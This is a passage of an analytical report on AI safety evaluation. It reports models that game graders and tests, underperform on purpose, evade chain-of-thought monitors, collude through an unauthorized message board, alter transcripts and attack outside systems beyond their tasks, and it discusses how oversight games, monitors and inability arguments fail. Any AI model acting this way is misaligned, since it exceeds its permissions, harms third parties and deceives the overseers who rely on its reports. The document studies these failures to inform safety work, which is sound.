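| The same | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Better-protected grader | Average of 13 models | 6.5% | 0.8% |

The last row comes from Thaman and the others from Zhong and colleagues, all on tasks with contradictory tests. The strictest instructions told the model to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to force the code to pass. They nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on puzzles but barely reduced it on real software. On real software, the option to stop worked much better than these instructions for OpenAI's models, but much less well for Claude Opus 4.1.

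In METR's tests, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. It still planned to cheat in most runs, including 14 of the 20 in which the prompt said the work would help scientists. One possible reason is that the impossible tasks gave models an acceptable alternative to cheating, which was to report a faulty test. METR's task had no fault to report, so the alternative was a lower score.

Repairs to the grader depend less on the model's cooperation. Thaman's repairs included keeping the grader's files out of reach, checking each step and rejecting any output in the wrong format. They barely changed the share of tasks that models solved, which went from 83.2 per cent to 82.8 per cent. The 6.5 per cent starting rate is higher than the 4.6 per cent average for the individual models, so the two figures probably cover different sets of runs.

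Hiding the tests in ImpossibleBench cut successful cheating almost to zero, but it also made models worse at the original, solvable tasks. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored their performance. Read-only access worked well against Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it didn't stop models from writing code that recognized a particular test and returned the output needed to pass.

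A remaining exploit rate of 0.8 per cent is low for a finished product but not for training. Small chances add up, as in the toy search. A thousand runs would contain about eight exploits, and reinforcement learning would make the ones that scored well more common. Thaman's models had not trained against the repaired grader, so the experiment doesn't show how long the repairs would last if they did. Thaman expects further repairs to bring diminishing returns unless developers keep improving their graders as models improve.

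METR recommends using each detected exploit to fix the scoring code. Punishing the model instead may teach it to cheat in ways the detector misses. But fixing the code doesn't remove the habit of looking for flaws, as Gui's sealed environment shows. Gui thinks that models learned this habit in training environments that leaked the answers. The study doesn't test that explanation. If it is right, a flaw in one training grader makes later graders fail sooner, because the policy has already learned to look for flaws.

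## How long can a monitor catch a stronger model?

Developers can repair only the flaws they know about, so they also rely on monitors to notice when a policy exploits one they don't. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* quotes an essay in which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano worries about policies that seek influence, which may behave well in training simply because good scores bring influence. He wrote that attempts to suppress such policies rest on "some kind of epistemic advantage" over them, so the monitor has to know or notice something that the policy can't conceal. Once the policy can outthink the monitor, it can avoid detection and perhaps compromise the monitor. If AI systems become more sophisticated than people, the monitors will have to be AI systems too, subject to the same pressures in training.

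A monitor that is less intelligent than the policy may still have an advantage if it can read the policy's private notes, or check actions that the policy doesn't know anyone checks. But seeing more does not always help. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* describes a hypothetical prison whose guards start watching one office block. The prisoners do better work there, and dig their tunnel from the next block instead.

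In the comments, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that developers can try to stop a hostile policy from arising at all, while nothing powerful is yet working against the detector. The detector still needs a very low failure rate, because a policy it misses by chance may become an adversary that is hard to remove. Shah assumed that capabilities would grow gradually, and said he would be much less optimistic if they jumped. His reply is therefore less reassuring if the capability gap is already large when the monitor is first applied to a policy that would work against it.

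### Four games and 400 points

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the effect of such a gap. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it.

| Game | What the overseen model tries to do | What the overseer tries to do | Estimated success of oversight at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
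| Mafia | Secretly eliminate villagers, of whom there are five, until no more of them are left than Mafia members | Identify the culprit and vote it out | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge of the answer it was assigned | Pick the correct answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a flaw in a program that still passes its tests | Spot the flaw | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Prevent the escape | 9.4% |

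The points are Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. A player who is g points behind wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(g/400)).

Two players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a player rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven. Every model in the study had a general rating from a website where people vote on models' answers. For each game, it also had one rating as overseer and another as the model overseen. The 400 points in the table are a gap in general rating, so their effect on the win rate depends on how much skill in each role increases with general ability.

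How much general ability helped attackers and overseers differed a great deal between games. In Mafia, stronger models were better in both roles, but improved faster as overseers. In Debate and Wargames, only the overseers improved. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more than overseers did. The stronger attackers produced working flaws more often, but were no better at hiding them.

The success rates also describe a chain of oversight, not a single game. Engels and colleagues calculated them for a trusted model that checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Suppose an overseer has a 200-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point in either role. Against a model 500 general points stronger, the overseer is 300 points behind and wins 15 per cent of the time. With one intermediate model halfway between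 them, the overseer at each step is only 50 points behind and wins 43 per cent of the time. Both steps have to succeed, which happens 18 per cent of the time. A second intermediate model lowers the figure to 16 per cent, because three steps now have to succeed. The table assumes the best number of steps for each game.

Debate has the highest figure, 51.7 per cent, but a judge who guesses is right half the time, so this is hardly better than no oversight. By these estimates, oversight fails in all four games when the gap is 400 points.

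The games show that the same general capability gap can have very different effects on different tasks, so a developer has to measure the gap on the task the monitor will actually perform. The games can't show the point at which a real monitor would fail. Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive rather than training them to, and they tested single steps and calculated the results for chains of steps. The hidden flaws were often obvious to people, and escaping in a role-play is very different from actually escaping. They also assumed that the two debaters would oppose each other, but advanced models might cooperate to fool the judge.

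The risk of failure also accumulates when oversight is repeated. Engels and colleagues define a half-life for control as the time it takes for the chance of having had no failures to fall to one half. If developers repeat oversight with every new model, and it fails irreversibly 1 per cent of the time, the half-life is 69 models. If it fails 10 per cent of the time, the half-life is between six and seven models.

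### Reading the reasoning

Many safeguards check only a model's inputs or outputs. Developers want them to use much less computation than the model, since they have to run on every request. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that if time-lock puzzles exist, then for some models no prompt filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. Time-lock puzzles are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve. The researchers concede that the model in their proof may be contrived, so the theorem rules out a general guarantee but is little evidence of how well today's filters work. The theorem doesn't apply to a filter as powerful as the model, but Ball and colleagues ask how anyone would make sure that such a filter could itself be trusted.

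A weaker monitor has a better chance if it can read the model's reasoning. Most leading models write out their intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent that, while attacking another company's servers, wrote that this was "arguably unauthorized" but that its goal was a solution. A monitor that could never have devised the attack could still understand that sentence. The monitor keeps this advantage as long as the model keeps writing such things down.

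Monitorability is the degree to which this works. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) divides it into legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). A fluent explanation that omits the decisive step is legible but lacks coverage.

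Several later studies use tests by Guan and colleagues that measure monitorability more directly. According to *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), the monitor gets the reasoning and some context, but not the final answer, and there are three kinds of test:

- In an intervention test, researchers add something to the prompt, such as a hint, and the monitor has to tell from the reasoning whether the hint influenced the answer.
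- A process test checks whether the reasoning reveals the steps that the task requires.
- In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to predict something about the answer, for example that the model cheated on a coding task with no honest solution.

The usual score combines sensitivity, the share of guilty runs the monitor flags, with specificity, the share of innocent runs it does not flag. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) multiplies the two. If only one run in a hundred is guilty, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99 per cent of the time but scores zero. A monitor that flags 90 per cent of guilty runs and clears 80 per cent of innocent ones scores a respectable 0.72, but in a thousand runs of which ten are guilty, it would raise nine true alarms and 198 false ones, and someone would have to check them all.

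Intervention tests need a correction because some runs would have succeeded without the hint. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) takes the share of successful runs that the monitor attributes to the hint and divides it by the smallest share the hint could have caused. If a hint raises the success rate from 40 to 80 per cent, it caused at least half of the successes. A monitor that attributes 30 per cent of the successes to the hint therefore scores 0.3/0.5, or 0.6.

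Until early 2026, most results favoured the monitors. Emmons and colleagues found several leading models highly monitorable on difficult benchmarks, though they warn that their method measures normal behaviour and can't replace tests with a model that tries to evade monitoring. BestHub's *Can We Trust AI?* summarizes an OpenAI study in which a monitor that read only the reasoning was far better at detecting abnormal results than one that saw only the actions. On tasks that test the process, longer reasoning was easier to monitor. This is encouraging because a model usually must reason longer on the difficult tasks where it could do the most harm.

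The most direct evidence came in March 2026, when *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) reported that OpenAI had given 13 reasoning models simple instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or use only lowercase letters. Across more than 13,000 tasks, the models could not follow these instructions reliably. They would presumably also struggle to keep a plan out of their reasoning.

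### What changed with Astra

Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra controls its chain of thought better and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection, and it sometimes carried out certain kinds of sabotage undetected. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's fuller account, which calls the decrease "substantial" and reports it at most output lengths.

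Forkast, a trade publication, reports that models' control over their reasoning rose from 16.1 per cent for Sol to 60.9 per cent for Astra. If that is right, the premise that models can't control their reasoning lost most of its support within half a year. Controlling reasoning is different from concealing it, though. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared control with monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the kind of control and the test of monitorability. OpenAI's direct measurements of monitorability are therefore stronger evidence than the control figure.

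OpenAI does not treat the monitor as defeated, since it has seen no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text. Evasion may therefore be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That leaves some margin on harder tasks, but perhaps less than hoped, since *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports failures even where a model needs its written reasoning to reach the answer.

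The other reason is that Astra seems better behaved. It evaded the monitor mostly because OpenAI asked it to, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol did. But flags count only the misbehaviour that a monitor detects. If each model had misbehaved on 100 tasks, and the monitor had caught 80 of Sol's cases and 40 of Astra's, flags would have halved with no change in behaviour. Nothing suggests that this explains the whole improvement, but a drop in flags is weak evidence of better behaviour when the monitor is also getting worse at detecting misbehaviour.

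*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* raises a similar doubt about a test in which OpenAI planted an improper way to get the answer. Sol tried to use it most of the time, and Astra never did. But Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in about half of the runs, so it may have recognized the test. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable, and that readers should take the limits of OpenAI's monitoring into account.

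*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* predicts that within a year the chain of thought will very probably be unable to do the job OpenAI now gives it. Two models are too few to establish a rate of decline, and part of the decline may depend on design choices. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at the reported use of looped Transformers, which pass their internal state through the same layers several times and so can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The experts mainly feared that competitors would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

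The loss should not have been a surprise. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that several OpenAI researchers had co-written a paper in mid-2025 that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can lose its advantage when the model gets smarter, but also when a developer changes the architecture, even if the new model is no more capable.

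### Agents that were supposed to work alone

The premise about collusion failed in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. OpenAI ran many copies as agents, each with its own task, and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 of these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

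Agents that share what they find are far stronger as a group than individually. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one in a thousand chance of finding a certain exploit. There is a 70 per cent chance that at least one finds it, and if that agent posts the exploit, all 1,200 have it. A developer who has tested a safeguard only against single agents may therefore greatly overestimate its safety margin.

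The agents also did things together that none could have done alone. They assigned one another work, and some joined experiments that put their own tasks at risk but produced information for the others. They were trying to fool the automated scorer, and Wijk and colleagues think they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how it worked. As in the tests of graders, the problem was worse on harder tasks. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had solved.

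The agents' ethical objections helped only a little. Some called the attack unethical and left. Another recognized that it shouldn't do unauthorized harm and paused, but went ahead after a different agent posted its approval. The agents also altered small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, which is worrying because people and monitors rely on these records.

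Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. Their findings are limited because they had only six days at OpenAI's offices and, because the transcripts were so long, delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI also supplied the data and could redact non-public information, though the investigators say they disclosed any other removal that mattered to their conclusions.

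The developers' premise that agents would stay separate depended on what the agents had learned to try as well as on what they could do. OpenAI believes that agents developed the habit of communicating in training that let them work together, then carried it into settings that didn't. During one training run, severe cases of unauthorized communication became more common. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings.

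The technical report from OpenAI shows how long it took people to understand what was happening.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents start leaving notes for one another during training |
| Late May | An internal team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the message board, but they see no need to stop the evaluation |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff take the compromised service offline |
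| 7–8 July | Evaluations resume, and agents create a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing its source |
| 19 July | A further alert prompts OpenAI to investigate and stop the evaluations |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to recognize that its own agents were involved, almost ten weeks after the first notes. The people who handled the July outage didn't understand why the message board mattered, although an internal team had seen such messages in May and other staff had traced them in June. A premise that "the monitor would catch it" should therefore also cover whether somebody will understand the alarm and have the authority to act.

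OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on these evaluations, so the incident didn't test whether they would have been good enough. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about their plans, but OpenAI made the estimate after the event, and during the investigation it had improved its monitors' ability to recognize this behaviour. It now requires such monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI also paused some of its training.

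Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents won't coordinate and escape their test environments. One of the investigators, giving her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last. The next group of agents may reveal less. OpenAI released Astra eight days after publishing its estimate of what the monitors would have caught, and Astra is less likely to write down the information a monitor needs.

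## How long does "the model cannot do it" hold?

A developer that doubts its monitors can still argue that a model is too weak to do serious harm even unmonitored. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call this an inability argument. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a given setting over a given period. The acceptable probability of catastrophe might be 0.1 per cent.

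Clymer and colleagues illustrate four kinds of safety argument with a robber and a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant (inability). An adult robber may be in jail (control) or may simply not steal (trustworthiness), or the head of a security firm may vouch for the diamond's safety (deference). Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as AI systems become more capable. Control arguments also depend on limits to the system's capabilities, because a jail holds only robbers who can't break out, but inability arguments fail sooner.

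### What the developer has to show

The developer's red team lists plans that a model or its users could carry out to cause harm if nothing restrained them. Testing whether a model can build a bioweapon would be dangerous, so the team chooses proxy tasks that a model would need to be able to do to carry out the plan. For an attack on a company's servers, the proxy might be spotting flaws in a login system. If the model fails the proxy tasks even after training on human demonstrations, the developer infers that it can't carry out the plan.

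For this inference to hold, the training must also draw out whatever ability the model has, and the model must not gain the ability later, while people are using it. The red team must also be about as good at finding harmful strategies as the users and the model itself. This last premise is hard to defend, because users can build scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and manages its work) that the red team never thought of.

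Clymer and colleagues therefore ask for a margin of safety, meaning evidence that the model is far from having the dangerous capability. A developer could test the model on easier versions of the dangerous task, or on its component steps. If the model fails even those, better scaffolding is less likely to make it dangerous.

They rate tests of dangerous capabilities as strong evidence that developers can mostly gather now, but rate the scalability of the "model cannot do it" argument as weak. To earn a "moderate" rating, the argument would have to work for systems that can automate half of all cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, in a large economy. Such systems could probably also earn money and copy themselves across the internet. The skills that make a model useful overlap with those that make it dangerous, so a developer who keeps improving a general-purpose model will eventually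 be unable to use this argument.

### One domain in 2026

Hacking shows how fast this can happen. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, estimates how long a set of hacking tasks would take human experts, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which would make it 2.8 times as long after a year. By February 2026, AISI's estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, which would make the length nearly six times as long after a year. Leaving out any single model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, leaves open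 whether they belong to a new, faster trend.

AISI also builds ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to combine many steps into a full attack. One range, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. GPT-5.5 was the second, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* presents this as a sign that the gains are not limited to one family of models.

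In May, AISI reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a range that no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. The model's name hadn't changed, so a developer who repeats these tests only for new releases could miss an improvement like this.

Success on a long chain of steps can rise abruptly even if the underlying skill improves smoothly. A model that gets each of 32 steps right 90 per cent of the time, and cannot retry, completes the chain in 3 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it completes the chain in 72 per cent. A developer who tests only complete attacks would see almost no warning of this rise, so the component steps should be tested as well.

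The early ranges had no active defenders and few defensive tools. AISI spent five months building a better-protected one, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its network has three separately administered parts, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automatic protection on its computers. AISI didn't plant a route for the model, which starts with a connection but no login and has to recover the scrambled password of the research network's administrator.

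AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while its two successors succeeded in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

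Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) cautions that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some of Windows' own protections, and that no security staff were watching the network. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who says the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization. But he notes that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one, and he thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own. An inability argument may still hold for an organization with a good security team, but no longer for businesses in general. Haigh advises organizations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably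 out of date.

OpenAI's own classifications changed just as quickly. Its Preparedness Framework, which links safeguards to dangerous capabilities, has a "High" and a "Critical" level for cyber capability. According to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, OpenAI first treated a release as High in February 2026, as a precaution. In August it said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and on 1 September, less than seven months after that first High classification, *Path to Astra* classified Astra as Critical. An inability argument fails once the developer can no longer rule out the capability, so for Astra it failed in August.

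OpenAI now relies on control. The GPT-6.2 system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates both Astra and Sol as Critical for cyber capability and says OpenAI applied its strongest safeguards yet. It also reports that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks and that OpenAI responded by adjusting what they refuse.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, can't fall back on control in this way, nor can they withdraw a model if a later discovery makes it dangerous. In 2025, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the leading ones on AISI's cyber tests. Haigh estimates that the gap is now four to six months and expects open models comparable to Astra in 2027.

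Some margin may remain at the top of the scale. Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber skills, gave Sol and Astra challenges on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

This resembles the graded test that Clymer and colleagues ask for, but the grades don't work well as a scale. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on hard than on medium. Neither model solved an Elite challenge, and the results at the other difficulty levels don't reliably indicate how close Astra came.

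### Old faults and new models

On Zero Energy, a misconfigured router gave the Astra models an advantage that AISI hadn't intended. They could make connections that appeared to come from inside the network, and so reach protected services without first breaking into the outer computers. Sol presumably had the same advantage and still solved nothing. As long as every model fails, testers have little reason to suspect that the range is easier than they intended.

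Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model broke into three real organizations during other misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. Mythos 5 also published a malicious package in a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) cites similar incidents in AISI's own testing and at Meta, alongside the attack on Hugging Face. The prompts had asked the models only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation.

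A weaker model in the same environments would have had the same way out, but it couldn't have broken into anything outside. A long run of uneventful tests with weak models is therefore no evidence that an environment is sealed. The developers thought they were relying on the environment, and perhaps didn't notice that they were relying on the models' weakness.

AISI tested what Astra would do in an environment simulated entirely by other language models, so no real system was at risk. It looked for supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker plants malicious code in software the target gets from someone else. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack on a forbidden target in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol. AISI had turned off the filters meant to block such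 activity, so these rates do not describe the public product, but they are relevant to a developer's own tests, which often run without the filters.

Testers now have to check an environment as if the model inside could exploit any fault in it. AISI kept Zero Energy disconnected from the internet, so the router fault could spoil the measurement but couldn't expose anyone outside. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation within the range and to test models from both outside and inside the simulated network.

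### A margin in hours

To say how long an inability argument will last, a developer has to measure how far the model is from gaining the ability in question. The best-known measure of general progress is the time horizon, introduced in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take people two hours.

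METR fits a curve to the results. If h is the horizon, a model completes a task that takes people time t with probability

1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the Elo formula with the logarithm of the task's length in place of the opponent's rating. Suppose h is eight hours and b is 1. The model then completes 80 per cent of two-hour tasks, 10 per cent of 72-hour tasks, and 1 per cent of tasks that take 792 hours, or about twenty working weeks.

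A 50 per cent horizon is therefore a poor choice of breaking point. If a single success would be a catastrophe, and attackers can try hundreds of times, a success rate of 1 per cent is too high. The formula may not hold for a task as long as twenty weeks, since the task may contain an obstacle that the model can never get past, but a developer can't assume that such an obstacle exists.

METR used the horizon in an argument of this kind in late 2025, when it judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was unlikely to automate AI research or survive on its own outside the company. The model's horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend, and METR knew of no change in its design or training that mattered for these risks. The true figure could have been anywhere from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, but even the upper end seemed far below what either task would require.

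Researchers disagree about how quickly such a margin shrinks. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. In August 2025, Greenblatt, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) used longer tasks and gave 89 days since 2024. AISI analysed METR's data for 80 per cent reliability and found a doubling time of 4.2 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the technology site The Information for a figure of roughly 3.6 months after METR's November 2026 update.

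| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, original | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Greenblatt, for 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| METR, January 2026 | 89 days | 17 times |
| AISI, METR's tasks at 80% reliability | 4.2 months | 7 times |
| METR's November update, via Faisal | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The highest estimate implies five times as much growth in a year as the lowest. The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods, and progress was slower before 2024. *METR Time Horizons* put the growth at about tenfold a year in early 2026. The post predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the training method behind much of the recent gain, takes up a large share of computing budgets. If Faisal's figure is right, the slowdown hadn't started by November.

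AI may also be speeding up its own development, in which case past doubling times are too long. METR spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarizes the result. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to the company's own index of benchmarks. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty. It estimates that the overall pace has doubled, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic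 in October 2026* (2026).

### When the tasks run out

All these rates depend on a measure that, by mid-2026, was failing for the strongest models. Only six of AISI's hacking tasks take people eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI could still calculate a horizon for the model only because it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, the newest models succeed too often for the calculation to work. METR had the same problem, and in May 2026 it warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

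In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
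| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is reasonable for ranking honest work but is the least cautious choice when arguing that a model is unable to do a task. Extracting a hidden answer doesn't show whether the model could do the task, and gaining unauthorized access is one of the abilities that a safety case has to address.

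METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, relying on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. The conclusion may well be right, but it rests on data from the developer and on the assumption that Sol did not break the trend, an assumption that the horizon measurement was supposed to test.

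METR has since added much longer tasks, and others that require judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled their report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Faisal, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But they did badly on tasks where success can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

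OpenAI's internal figures also suggest a shorter horizon for ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. If agents can do half of METR's week-long tasks but fewer than half of OpenAI's three-hour ones, the two horizons differ by a factor of more than ten. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with checkable answers, and that forecasts based on them greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice.

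Naam's objection is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon automate research, but it is much less reassuring about hacking. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked, so hacking is more like METR's tidy tasks than like choosing a research direction. Success rates also vary widely within research. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A developer who makes an inability argument has to measure the dangerous task itself, because an average over other tasks could be far too high or too low.

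Even a perfect set of tasks would not give the margin a proper unit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that benchmarks can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. An extra percentage point on a benchmark may reflect a tiny improvement or a huge one, whereas a degree Celsius is always the same size. For tasks such as making a scientific breakthrough or causing a catastrophe, going from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding matters more than all later gains. Measuring task length in hours doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows whether going from one minute to two takes as much extra ability as going from one week to two.

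### What a failed attempt leaves open

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in a test and what it could do with better prompting, tools, training or effort. A safety case has to account for what the model could do, so the gap makes every measured margin an overestimate, by an amount the tester doesn't know.

The token budget alone can account for a large gap in measured performance. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. Under the 2.5 million token limit that AISI uses for its time horizons, that run would have ended 3 per cent of the way through, and Zero Energy would probably have looked safe from every model. On The Last Ones, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that performance would probably keep improving beyond that. AISI therefore treats the Zero Energy results as a lower bound on what these models can do, and adds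 that better scaffolding or a human guide could improve the results.

As in the toy search, a few failed attempts are weak evidence that a model cannot do a task. A model that failed twelve independent runs, the number AISI gave GPT-6.2 Astra, could still have up to a 22 per cent chance of success on each run, at 95 per cent confidence.

Clymer and colleagues call training on human demonstrations the current gold standard for finding hidden ability. If a model still can't do a task after this training, that is strong evidence that it can't do the task the way the demonstrators did. But it might succeed by a method they didn't use, or the demonstrations might be too few or too similar. Reinforcement learning gives weaker evidence when it fails, because it can only reward successes the model happens to produce. A sufficiently advanced model might even resist the training in order to hide what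 it can do.

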